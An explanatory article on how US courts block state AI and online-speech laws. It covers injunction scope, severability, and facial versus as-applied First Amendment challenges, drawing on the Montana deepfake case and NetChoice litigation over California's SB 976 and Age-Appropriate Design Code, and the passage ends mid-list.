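# Narrow and broad court remedies against AI laws: facial challenges, party-limited injunctions and severability

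## How a US court stops a statute

In the United States, a person or company can ask a court to stop officials from enforcing a statute that violates the Constitution. If the court agrees, it has to decide how much of the statute to block, and for whom. In September 2026 Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled against the state's 2025 law on deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered media) in election advertising. Her order only stops officials from enforcing the law against a former legislator, Dan Bartel, and a political committee, Accountability in State Government, as Lutey (2026) explains under the broader headline *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Anyone else who makes such ads still has to obey the law.

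A court can block a statute in whole or in part. A judge can bar enforcement against everybody, hold that officials may not use the law against satire, for example, while leaving it in force against forgeries, or disable one clause and keep the rest. Depending on the remedy, a legislature that has written AI safety rules may lose one sentence or the whole act.

### Suing before enforcement

A company that thinks an AI law is unconstitutional can challenge it in a pre-enforcement suit, without first breaking the law and being penalized. Federal courts decide only real disputes, so the plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury that the defendant causes and that a ruling would cure. In a pre-enforcement suit, the injury is the threat of punishment. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), plaintiffs must show that they intend to do something the Constitution arguably protects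 and the law arguably forbids, and that they face a credible threat of enforcement. In a recent election case that LegalReader reported, the court asked whether the threat was "sufficiently imminent".

The Montana plaintiffs had better evidence of a threat of enforcement than most. Their flyers used synthetic media to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, an entry in an online tracker of suits against state AI laws, three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, wrote to the committee that he was investigating. Around the time of the August hearing, Gallus said he would dismiss the complaints because the flyers were satire, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. That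 might have ended the case, since without a threat there is no dispute. But Bartel planned to keep mailing flyers, and the plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Schulman, pointed out that Gallus had addressed only three past complaints. Watters held that the case was still live.

A challenger must next decide whom to sue. Sovereign immunity generally keeps private parties from suing a state in federal court without its consent, but *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, allows them to sue state officials to stop enforcement. The Court reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law cannot be acting with the state's authority, so a suit to restrain that official is not a suit against the state. The official must have some duty to enforce the law in question and must threaten to enforce it.

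This is why these cases name officeholders as defendants. Accountability in State Government's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists the state attorney general, a county attorney and Gallus, each "in his official capacity". The choice of defendants matters because, where a law lets private people sue, an injunction against officials leaves those suits open. The Montana Legislature's deepfake act provides for damages and court-ordered relief as well as complaints to the commissioner.

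Plaintiffs usually ask for two kinds of relief. A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to do anything. An injunction is a command, and an official who disobeys it risks contempt of court. Since a lawsuit can take years, plaintiffs often seek a preliminary injunction early, to stop enforcement while the case goes on. The judge weighs the likelihood of success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest, so anything the judge writes about the Constitution at this stage is a forecast. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) correctly uses the word "likely" for such a forecast. A permanent injunction comes only with the final judgment.

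Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction. A state that wins at this stage keeps its law in force but has not yet shown that the law is valid. In California, the AI company xAI sued over AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, and xAI appealed. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), Bernal warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" in the end, and as of June the law was in force and the appeal was pending.

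### The order binds officials and leaves the text alone

An injunction against a statute orders certain people not to enforce it and leaves its text unchanged. It takes the same form as other injunctions, such as the one in *Rosado v. Bondi*, a 2026 case against federal officials. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* lists things that the defendants, their officers and their agents shall not do.

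In *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (2018), Jonathan Mitchell, a former solicitor general of Texas, argues that federal courts have no power to delete, veto or suspend a law. He says they can only decline to apply it in the case before them and forbid officials to enforce it while the order lasts. He calls the imaginary order that would do more a "writ of erasure". He compares a court that enjoins a statute to a president who tells subordinates not to enforce one, and whose successor can withdraw the instruction and prosecute people who broke the law in the meantime. The opposite view is widespread. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, listed the press, government officials, courts and first-year law students among those who think that courts erase laws.

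One of Mitchell's main examples is the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which outlawed racial discrimination in places such as inns and theatres. In 1883 the Supreme Court threw out indictments of private owners because Congress could not forbid purely private discrimination. Congress never repealed the provisions. He argues that they could still have governed segregation required by a state, or discrimination on ships at sea, where Congress did have power, but later courts treated them as gone. He is a little hard on the ship case, *Butts v. Merchants & Miners Transportation Co.* (1913). The Court reasoned there that Congress had meant the act to apply everywhere alike, and that judges could not preserve only its application to the high seas. That reasoning may be wrong, but it is about severability and doesn't depend on the text having ceased to exist.

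For a company, the theory matters most after a reversal. Suppose an AI developer wins a preliminary injunction against a reporting law, files no reports for two years, and then loses on appeal. If Mitchell is right, officials can seek penalties for those two years, because the law was in force throughout and the injunction only stopped them from enforcing it. Even a "permanent" injunction can be lifted under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure if the law it was based on has changed. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Supreme Court used that rule to end a twelve-year-old injunction that had kept New York City from sending public-school teachers into parochial schools.

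The developer would have some defences. Mitchell himself mentions the statute of limitations, if the injunction lasted long enough, and mistake of law or due process, for people who relied on a court's opinion.

The view that a statute's text survives a ruling against it is orthodox. The Supreme Court wrote in *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), which Mitchell quotes, that a declaratory judgment "cannot make even an unconstitutional statute disappear". It is less settled whether people can later be penalized for what they did while an injunction protected them. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice Stevens wrote that a federal judge cannot grant immunity from such penalties, Justice Marshall wrote that a judge can, and the Court left the question open. Mitchell also had, or soon acquired, a stake in the idea that enjoined statutes survive, since he helped to design the 2021 Texas abortion law,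 which relies on private lawsuits to escape injunctions against officials. A cautious company will treat retroactive penalties as a real risk of uncertain size, and some will keep complying with a law while it is enjoined.

### Three questions about any ruling

How much of a statute still operates after a ruling depends on which applications are invalid, whom the order protects, and which other provisions become invalid as a result.

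An application of a law is its use against one kind of actor for one kind of conduct. Using Montana's law against a satirical flyer is one application, and using it against a forged recording of a candidate is another. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff claims that a law is invalid in all its applications or, in a First Amendment case, in a substantial share of them. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court must survey the law's full range of applications before ruling on such a challenge. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff contests the law only as it applies to the plaintiff's own conduct.

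A party-limited injunction bars enforcement of a statute only against the plaintiffs, or against the members of an association that sues for them, while a universal injunction bars enforcement against anyone. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have mostly had to use party-limited injunctions. Severability is whether the valid parts of a statute stay in force after a court holds another part invalid.

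These answers vary independently, as an invented statute will show. Section 1 bans unlabelled AI images of candidates. Section 2 requires sellers of political ads to keep a public file of the AI images they run. A satirist sues over section 1.

Suppose the judge finds that section 1 restricts so much legitimate speech that it is invalid on its face. The injunction may still protect only the satirist. A political committee would have a strong argument that section 1 is invalid, but officials could still open a case against it because no order protects it. Section 2 remains in force for everyone if the judge finds it severable.

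If the judge holds only that section 1 cannot apply to this plaintiff's satire, the constitutional ruling is narrow, but severability still matters because a court must ask whether the legislature would have wanted the ban with that exception. If not, section 1 fails for forgers too. And if section 2 covers only the images that section 1 bans, its rules on ad sellers' files may also fail.

Watters's ruling looks more like the first version. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, she found that the Montana law restricts speech by content and viewpoint and is too loosely tailored. Many other advertisers could raise the same objection, but she cited *CASA* and limited relief to the two plaintiffs.

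### Why AI rules meet the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it binds the states through the Fourteenth. A court hearing a speech challenge must first classify the law, and the classification often decides the case.

A content-based law treats speech differently because of its subject or message. Courts are especially suspicious of viewpoint-based laws, a type of content-based law that favours one side of an argument. Both face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. In Montana's case, Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the tailoring inadequate. A content-neutral law, such as a noise limit that applies whatever the loudspeaker is playing, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest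 and a reasonable fit.

Courts apply easier tests to laws regulating commercial speech, mainly advertising. The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires that the law directly advance a substantial state interest without regulating more than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies to compelled disclosures. The state may require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court applies *Zauderer*, but that courts now disagree about when to use it.

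Rules about AI are less obviously speech rules. The easiest case is a person who uses AI to make something expressive. Christopher Kohls makes videos about politicians with altered or generated sound and pictures, and he sued California's attorney general and secretary of state over an election deepfake law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) treats those videos as political speech, and the software hardly matters to the analysis. The law is much less settled when a chatbot composes the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

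Software raises a different difficulty because code both expresses ideas and does things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, applying only intermediate scrutiny because the law was aimed at what the program did. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, software that turns ordinary photographs of people into nude images, also regulates a tool, and xAI challenged it under the First Amendment. A judge refused to suspend the ban, on grounds that don't resolve whether such a tool is speech. He found that the balance of equities weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objected that he had also held xAI's delay of almost three months against it.

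Company reports matter most for AI safety. Courts treat a law that makes a developer publish its safety plan or describe its training data as compelled speech, because it dictates what the developer must talk about. In the AB 2013 case, Bernal started from strict scrutiny, the strictest test. He moved to the commercial speech tests because the training data summaries would probably help customers compare AI models, but he chose the intermediate *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The appeal could change which test applies.

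### Why the statutes are mostly state laws

Congress has stalled on AI regulation, while states have passed their own laws. California and New York require developers of the largest models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack, and by June 2026 the Illinois legislature had sent the governor a bill that would also require an independent audit, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). President Trump had already ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Legislators still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

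Congress may still act on AI. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told his party's leaders in a letter dated November 19, 2026 that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). A day later, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress.

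A federal judge applies federal law to decide whether a state AI law is unconstitutional, but applies the state's own law to decide which provisions survive if part of it is. Two states could therefore pass the same AI bill, lose on the same constitutional point, and keep different parts of the bill.

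## Facial and as-applied challenges

A plaintiff can bring an as-applied challenge to an AI law, which contests only the law's use against the plaintiff's own conduct, or a facial challenge, which contests its use against people in general. One lawsuit can include both, and either can target a single provision.

Facial and as-applied challenges require different evidence. A satirist who challenges a deepfake law as applied has to prove only what is in their own videos. To win a facial challenge, they also have to show how the law affects forgers, broadcasters, ad agencies and everyone else it covers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Montana and seven other western states, decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in 2025. Judge Ryan Nelson warned in that case that the two kinds of challenge differ in more than how many people a ruling protects.

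Facial and as-applied challenges also differ in whose rights the court considers. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, argued in that case that age checks would deter people from using websites. The judges did not consider that harm in the as-applied challenge because internet users in general are not NetChoice's members. In a First Amendment facial challenge, plaintiffs may rely on the speech of people outside the case. Even someone whose own speech the state can lawfully punish may argue that the law restricts too much of other people's speech.

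A company can bring a facial or an as-applied challenge before the state enforces a law if the threat of enforcement is credible. In 2025, NetChoice won an as-applied ruling on one provision of a California act while a court order was still keeping the state from enforcing any of it. Masnick writes in *netchoice v. paxton*, a page of posts on Techdirt, that a company bringing an as-applied challenge effectively has to wait until the state uses the law against it, but this is too pessimistic.

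### How many applications must be invalid

Outside the First Amendment, a single valid application of a law is usually enough to defeat a facial challenge. The rule comes from *United States v. Salerno* (1987). A judge had jailed Anthony Salerno, an alleged Mafia boss, before his trial under a 1984 law that let courts detain dangerous defendants without bail, and Salerno argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face. The Supreme Court said that a challenger must establish that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid". Since the government could constitutionally detain some defendants after a proper hearing, the Court upheld the law, even though a judge might misuse it in other cases.

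Plaintiffs face a less demanding standard in First Amendment facial challenges. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court majority, restated the overbreadth rule, under which a law is invalid on its face if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep". A law can therefore fail even if it has many proper uses. The Court relaxed the usual standard to protect free expression. People who fear prosecution tend to keep quiet rather than sue, so a law that forbids a great deal of protected speech might suppress it for years without any of them challenging the law in court.

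*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how hard even the easier rule is to meet. Helaman Hansen took money from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become US citizens through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country illegally. The First Amendment did not protect his fraud, but he argued that the words "encourages or induces" would also cover a grandmother who tells an undocumented grandson to stay. The Ninth Circuit agreed and held the law overbroad.

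The Supreme Court reversed. It read the words in their narrower criminal-law sense, as covering people who purposely solicit or assist a specific illegal act. That reading excluded most of Hansen's examples before the Court compared the law's unlawful applications with its lawful ones. The Court added that even if the law still reached some protected speech, the ratio of unlawful to lawful applications was not "lopsided" enough to strike it down. When the ratio is not lopsided, courts must address the unlawful applications case by case.

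### The steps in *Moody*

*Moody* concerned two 2021 laws that restricted how large internet platforms moderate users' posts. Florida's applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users, and Texas's to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. Both required platforms to explain removals to the users affected. NetChoice and another trade association brought facial challenges. One appeals court kept Florida's law blocked, and another ruled for Texas.

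The justices unanimously threw out both rulings because the lower courts had focused almost entirely on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Kagan wrote that they had treated the cases "more like as-applied claims than like facial ones". She then explained what they should have done.

A court must first determine which activities, by which actors, the law covers. Florida's definition of a social media platform included search engines and any "information service" that gives multiple users access to a server, so a court would have to decide whether the law governed how Gmail filters email, how Etsy displays customer reviews, how Venmo manages payments between friends, or how Uber runs. A list of companies isn't enough, because one company may offer several services. Facebook, for example, has direct messages and event pages as well as a feed.

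The court must next decide which of these applications violate the First Amendment. It must ask, for every covered service, whether the limits on moderation intrude on an editorial choice. Facebook makes such choices when it arranges a feed, but perhaps not when it delivers a private message. The court must also ask, for each service, whether the duty to explain removals would unduly burden expression.

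The court then weighs the invalid applications against the valid ones. Kagan gave little guidance on how to do this. She said the News Feed and the YouTube homepage might be the main things these laws regulate and might deserve "just that weight". She also said the lawyers might have focused on them for tactical reasons, leaving a large group of constitutional applications unexamined.

The Supreme Court left this work to the lower courts, but the majority said that Texas probably could not apply its law to the two main feeds. Justice Clarence Thomas complained that his colleagues were doing what they had just told the lower courts not to do. He had a point, but the majority called its view of the feeds one input into the weighing and did not treat it as an answer to the facial challenge.

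### The denominator

Judges sometimes describe this weighing as a fraction, with the law's unconstitutional applications as the numerator and all its applications as the denominator. Plaintiffs tend to bring evidence about the numerator because it consists of the applications they complain about.

Suppose a law forbids chatbots to discuss a user's mood with anyone under 18, and the ban is unconstitutional for the 60 companies that make companion or general-purpose chatbots but valid for everyone else. If the law covers 80 companies, 75% of its applications are invalid, and a court would probably strike it down on its face. If it also covers 920 shops, banks and airlines with customer-service bots, the invalid share drops to 6% and the law survives a facial challenge, although the ban is still unconstitutional for the 60.

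Suppose the law covers 1,000 companies, but the plaintiffs have evidence about only 160 of them, with 60 invalid applications and 100 valid ones. The share of invalid applications could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. The Ninth Circuit presumes that unchallenged applications are constitutional, so it would treat only 6% as invalid.

The percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what the court counts. If the 60 chatbots handle 95 of every 100 conversations, the ban is invalid for 6% of companies but 95% of conversations. The Supreme Court has not said which figure matters. Some applications are also more serious than others. A ban on political speech does more harm than a ban on small talk by an airline's bot. Lawyers can also invent any number of examples for either side, which is why *Hansen* requires realistic ones.

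The Court has also never named a percentage, and its wordings of the test don't quite agree. Thirty percent might be a "substantial number" of applications. But *Moody* also requires invalid applications to "substantially outweigh" the valid ones, which 30% cannot do if each counts equally. By March 2026, the Ninth Circuit was using the phrase "substantial majority" in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), so a careful plaintiff will prepare to meet the strictest version.

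### Feeds and like counts in SB 976

The Ninth Circuit has applied *Moody* to two California laws about children online. The 2025 case concerned SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. The act bars websites from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. It defines such a feed as one that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. With some exceptions, the act applies to any site or app that offers an addictive feed as a significant part of its service.

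NetChoice's facial challenge to the feed rules failed at both early steps. NetChoice has dozens of members but named only six platforms that it thought the act covered, and it described how just three of them work: YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. That left the judges to guess about thousands of other sites, including ESPN, the *Wall Street Journal*, Neopets, Chess.com and Airbnb.

NetChoice also didn't explain how other companies' recommendation algorithms work, and the constitutional answer depends on that. An algorithm that carries out a company's editorial policy, for instance by demoting posts that break its rules, is likely to be expressive, while one that only responds to what a user has clicked on probably isn't. The judges decided only that some feeds may be speech and others may not be. For similar reasons, they held that an association could not bring the as-applied challenge to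 the feed rules without its members' participation.

The judges held that a different provision of SB 976 was invalid on its face. It requires default settings that hide from minors how many likes or other responses a post has received. The judges found that this restricts speech because of its content and fails strict scrutiny. They did not require a site-by-site review because they thought the provision applied in the same way to every covered site. They could not assess a future duty to check users' ages, however, because the attorney general had not yet written the rules and the duty's applications were therefore unknown.

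An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, argues that the judges required too little of NetChoice in its challenge to the provision on like counts. The provision also covers "other forms of feedback", which could include an automatic view count on YouTube or a person's comment on Reddit, and these may deserve different levels of protection. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the court pictured Instagram's likes and assumed that everything else was similar. It concludes that plaintiffs bringing facial challenges can now skip building a factual record if judges can easily imagine what a provision does, but must otherwise build one, which may be impossible. Legislators could exploit this by writing vaguer and broader laws.

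The criticism of the like-count ruling seems right, because the court never asked what "feedback" includes. But some shortcut is hard to avoid. If every covered business has the same duty, and the duty has the same defect each time, more declarations would add nothing. It is hard, though, to know when the applications are that similar.

### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

The case about California's other law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, has lasted longer. The legislature passed the act unanimously in 2022 to protect the privacy and safety of children online. It applies to businesses whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18, and carries penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation. NetChoice sued before the act took effect, and in September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal district court in Northern California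 blocked all of it.

In August 2024, a few weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of Freeman's injunction because she had not done the facial analysis that the Supreme Court now required. It kept the block on a duty to assess and reduce risks to children and on a clause that gave businesses time to correct violations. NetChoice then returned to Freeman with a broader argument, that the act's definition of the businesses it covers itself sorts them by the content of their speech, so strict scrutiny applies to the whole act. Freeman agreed and blocked the whole act again. She also blocked seven provisions individually as a fallback.

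On March 12, 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that too. The act lists six indicators that a service is likely to be accessed by children:

- (A) The service is "directed to children" as an existing federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, defines that phrase.
- (B) Reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
- (C) It carries advertisements marketed to children.
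- (D) It is substantially similar to a service that meets (B).
- (E) It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music and celebrities.
- (F) The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

Judge Milan Smith read the list as a set of alternatives, so any one indicator is enough. That reading decided the issue because it meant that any First Amendment problem with the definition could not be the same in every application. A business checking itself against (C) or (E) may have to look at what it publishes, which is the kind of sorting NetChoice complained about, but one that meets (B) or (F) only has to look at who its users are.

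California's lawyers pointed out that children can use ride-share services such as Lyft and Waymo, ticket sellers such as StubHub and Ticketmaster, and payment apps such as Venmo. If enough children do, these companies fall under (B) or (F), whatever content they carry. NetChoice did not directly answer these examples. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that few children may use such services and that nobody had produced evidence either way. Because NetChoice had the burden of proof, the lack of evidence counted against it, and its challenge to the whole act failed.

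NetChoice cited several district court rulings, from states including Georgia, Mississippi and Utah, in which judges found that a law's coverage definition triggered First Amendment review of the entire law. Smith distinguished those rulings because the laws specifically targeted social media and, in the judges' view, separated one type of speech from another, such as social posts from news or shopping. California's definition is much broader, which helped it survive.

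The appeals court reasoned similarly about age estimation. The code requires a business to estimate the ages of its child users "with a reasonable level of certainty", in proportion to the risks from its handling of data, or else to give every user children's privacy protections. Freeman thought that this impeded speech in every application. The appeals judges pointed out that the provision does not mention restricting content, and that a business can skip age estimation by giving everyone those protections. Freeman had also assumed that companies would need to collect more sensitive data, although the state had offered evidence of methods that do not require this.

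The judges left open whether the age rule is valid. They saw a possible argument for NetChoice in the phrase "data management practices", which another part of the act defines partly by reference to harmful content. If that definition also governs the age rule, the First Amendment may apply to the rule. Freeman must consider that question with a fuller record of how the rule works in practice.

NetChoice won on five provisions about data use and manipulative design, which the court kept blocked because they are too vague. According to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the ruling lets California enforce the age rule and duties such as high-privacy default settings and child-friendly privacy notices. The firm advises companies whose services involve expressive content to start documenting how the code burdens them, in case they need to bring as-applied challenges later.

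### TikTok's as-applied challenge

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law only as it applied to the parties challenging it. Congress had passed the law in 2024, and it would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and some users sued. Because the Court considered the law only as applied to them, it could focus on what data TikTok collects from its roughly 170 million American users and whether the Chinese government could obtain it, without examining how other apps work.

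Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026), a law firm's review of that year's speech rulings, notes that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. The plaintiffs argued that the law was content-based because its general procedure for designating other foreign-controlled apps exempts platforms mainly for product, business or travel reviews. The Court took an as-applied approach and declined to decide that question, because Congress had named TikTok directly and the exemption played no part in TikTok's case. NetChoice made a similar argument about SB 976's exemption for shopping and review sites. The Ninth Circuit had to answer that one, and it called the question close and ruled for the state.

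The result in *TikTok* is correspondingly narrow. The justices stressed that a law aimed at a different speaker would need its own analysis. If the government uses the general procedure against another company, that company can still argue that the exemption is unconstitutional.

### The argument for suing one party at a time

Federal judges now regularly tell technology companies to bring as-applied challenges. They reason that a court's job is to settle the dispute between the parties in front of it, and that this dispute is over once the judge has decided whether the state may enforce the law against the plaintiff. Justice Thomas takes this idea furthest, arguing in his *Moody* opinion that Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", forbids facial rulings altogether. No other justice joined that opinion, and the majority disfavours facial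 challenges but allows them.

In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett showed that First Amendment protection can depend heavily on the details of a single service. If people at a company decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human editorial choice, and the First Amendment protects it. An algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like might be different. Barrett left open whether any person has chosen what to say when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. She thought that a court trying to answer such questions for every platform at once would probably "bite off more than it can chew".

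If the answers vary this much, a judge who rules for everyone at once will often be guessing. A wrong guess is undemocratic because it stops the state from applying a law in constitutional ways that elected legislators chose. The last part of the argument is that as-applied suits make such guesses unnecessary, because companies with good claims can win them while the rest of the law stays in force.

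Critics mostly attack that last part, pointing out that *Moody* may require something impossible. Barrett herself called the task "daunting, if not impossible", and the Ninth Circuit admitted that current doctrine might make it unrealistic to show what is needed. NetChoice would need to explain the algorithms of companies that compete with its members and do not want to reveal them. The process is also slow. Masnick and Gellis report in *facial challenge*, another page of Techdirt posts, that the Florida case was heading for trial in June 2026, five years after Judge Robert Hinkle first found the law unconstitutional.

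The judges reply that nobody has to bring a facial challenge. This is a strong reply to NetChoice, which gave its as-applied claims one sentence in its second motion against the Design Code. NetChoice could also have named more of the platforms it thought the laws covered, which would not have required confidential information. But the reply doesn't show that the test works. If nobody can satisfy the test, it abolishes facial challenges in practice, even though courts still nominally permit them, and only Justice Thomas has openly argued for abolishing them.

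It would also be a break with the past. Richard Fallon, a Harvard law professor, reviewed several terms of Supreme Court decisions in *Fact and Fiction About Facial Challenges* (2011) and found that facial challenges were common and often succeeded, although the justices described them as rare. The Harvard comment cites the article for the point that the Court often allowed such challenges without much concern for its own strict requirements. Fallon had explained why in an earlier article. A court normally has to give a reason why a law is invalid as applied to the plaintiff, and sometimes that reason plainly applies to everyone else, as in the like-count ruling. On this view, a facial ruling can be a by-product of deciding an ordinary case.

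Another objection is that as-applied suits can leave speech restricted while they proceed. Suppose one AI company wins an as-applied ruling that it need not keep its chatbot off some subject. A competitor with the same complaint still faces penalties and may keep its own chatbot off the subject rather than risk them. Defenders of as-applied suits can answer that courts can act early. The Ninth Circuit, for example, kept California from enforcing any of SB 976 while it considered NetChoice's appeal. An appeals court's reasoning also binds the trial judges below it, so the competitor's own case should be short. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the competitor has little to rely on in the months before an appeal.

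The objection about small speakers is harder to answer. Google can afford a lawsuit about its own algorithm, but someone who runs a chess forum or gives away a small language model probably can't. Joining an association doesn't always help, as the ruling on the SB 976 feeds shows. Fee awards are a partial remedy, since plaintiffs who win a civil rights case can usually recover their legal fees from the state. However, the Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that plaintiffs can't recover fees if they win only a preliminary injunction and the state then repeals the law. Advocacy groups also sometimes represent small speakers for free. In the Montana deepfake case, an individual and a small political committee sued and won.

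Preferring as-applied suits is reasonable for personalized feeds and chatbots, where much depends on how each system works, provided that the companies can bring such suits in practice. The case for as-applied suits is much weaker when a rule puts the same unconstitutional duty on everyone.

### The Supreme Court in 2026

The main free speech ruling of 2026 also fits the narrower pattern. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to use "any practice or treatment" to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who offers talk therapy challenged the ban. On March 31 the Supreme Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that strict scrutiny applies when a state regulates talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains. The ban also covers physical treatments, which raise different questions.

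The Court also allowed Texas to enforce a law requiring app stores to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. The order only covers enforcement while the litigation continues, so it does not settle whether the law is valid.

The overbreadth rule may return to the Supreme Court in a dispute over an Ohio law that requires social media platforms to get a parent's consent before children under 16 can use them. NetChoice brought both an ordinary facial challenge and an overbreadth challenge based on the rights of young users, and lost on appeal in June 2026, as internetcases' *Ohio children's social media law upheld on appeal* reports. In October, NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court, arguing that the law blocks access to "massive quantities" of protected speech, according to MediaPost's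 *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

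## Three ways a facial challenge still succeeds

Companies and speakers have kept winning facial challenges since *Moody*, mostly with arguments that don't require them to survey every app and website. They can show that a provision is unconstitutional for the same reason wherever it applies, that people can't tell what it forbids, or that it singles out speech for its content or viewpoint. Courts have blocked California provisions on each of these grounds. The content argument is the least reliable because courts disagree about how much of a statute a content-based distinction affects.

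### The same fault in every application

The leading case is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raise money in the state to give the attorney general a tax form, Schedule B, naming their largest donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 that year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. Officials were supposed to keep the names confidential, but the foundation, a conservative charity, found nearly 2,000 of the forms on the attorney general's public website. The foundation and another charity argued that donors who feared exposure would stop giving, and that the requirement therefore violated the First Amendment right to freedom of association.

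The Supreme Court asked whether the state had narrowly tailored the demand to an important interest. California's interest in policing charity fraud was important, but after a trial the district judge had found no concrete instance in which collecting Schedule B in advance had helped an investigation. Officials who suspected a particular charity could demand the form from that charity alone.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, cited the overbreadth test but found no valid applications to weigh against the invalid ones. The lack of tailoring, he wrote, was "categorical—present in every case". The problem was the state's reason for collecting the forms, which was equally weak for every charity, so more evidence about individual charities could not have changed the conclusion.

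Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that many donors would not mind if the state knew their names. If that were true of the donors to 50,000 of the 60,000 charities, Sotomayor would treat the demands for those donors' names as valid applications, and the facial challenge would fail. Roberts's opinion requires the state to justify any demand that might deter donors, so an unjustified demand is invalid even when no donor minds. Justice Kagan joined the dissent, but three years later, in *Moody*, she quoted the overbreadth test from Roberts's opinion.

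A challenger who relies on this argument must show that the provision imposes the same duty on everyone it covers, and that the duty is invalid for a reason that doesn't depend on who is complying. The Ninth Circuit accepted the argument against California's rules on content-moderation reports, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, and against the Design Code's impact assessments. The argument works best under the stricter tests, where the state must justify the law's design. Under *Zauderer*, the court must also decide whether a disclosure is unduly burdensome, and if the answer differs between a company with ten employees and one with ten thousand, as it may, the court would again have to compare applications.

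### Vagueness in the Design Code

A court can hold a vague law invalid on its face without comparing its constitutional and unconstitutional applications. Under the due process test that the Ninth Circuit applied to the Design Code in March 2026, a law is invalid if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply the test more rigorously when a law affects speech, because people who can't tell what is prohibited tend to avoid lawful speech too.

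NetChoice needed this argument. Judge Freeman had decided that its First Amendment challenge to the code's limits on data use and manipulative design would probably fail, but that its vagueness challenge to the same provisions would probably succeed. The appeals judges agreed with her about vagueness. The five provisions say that a business whose service children are likely to use may not:

- use a child's personal information in ways that are "materially detrimental" to the child's physical or mental health or well-being, if it knows this or has reason to know it;
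- profile children by default, unless it has appropriate safeguards and either needs the profiling for the feature a child is using or can show a compelling reason why profiling is in "the best interests of children";
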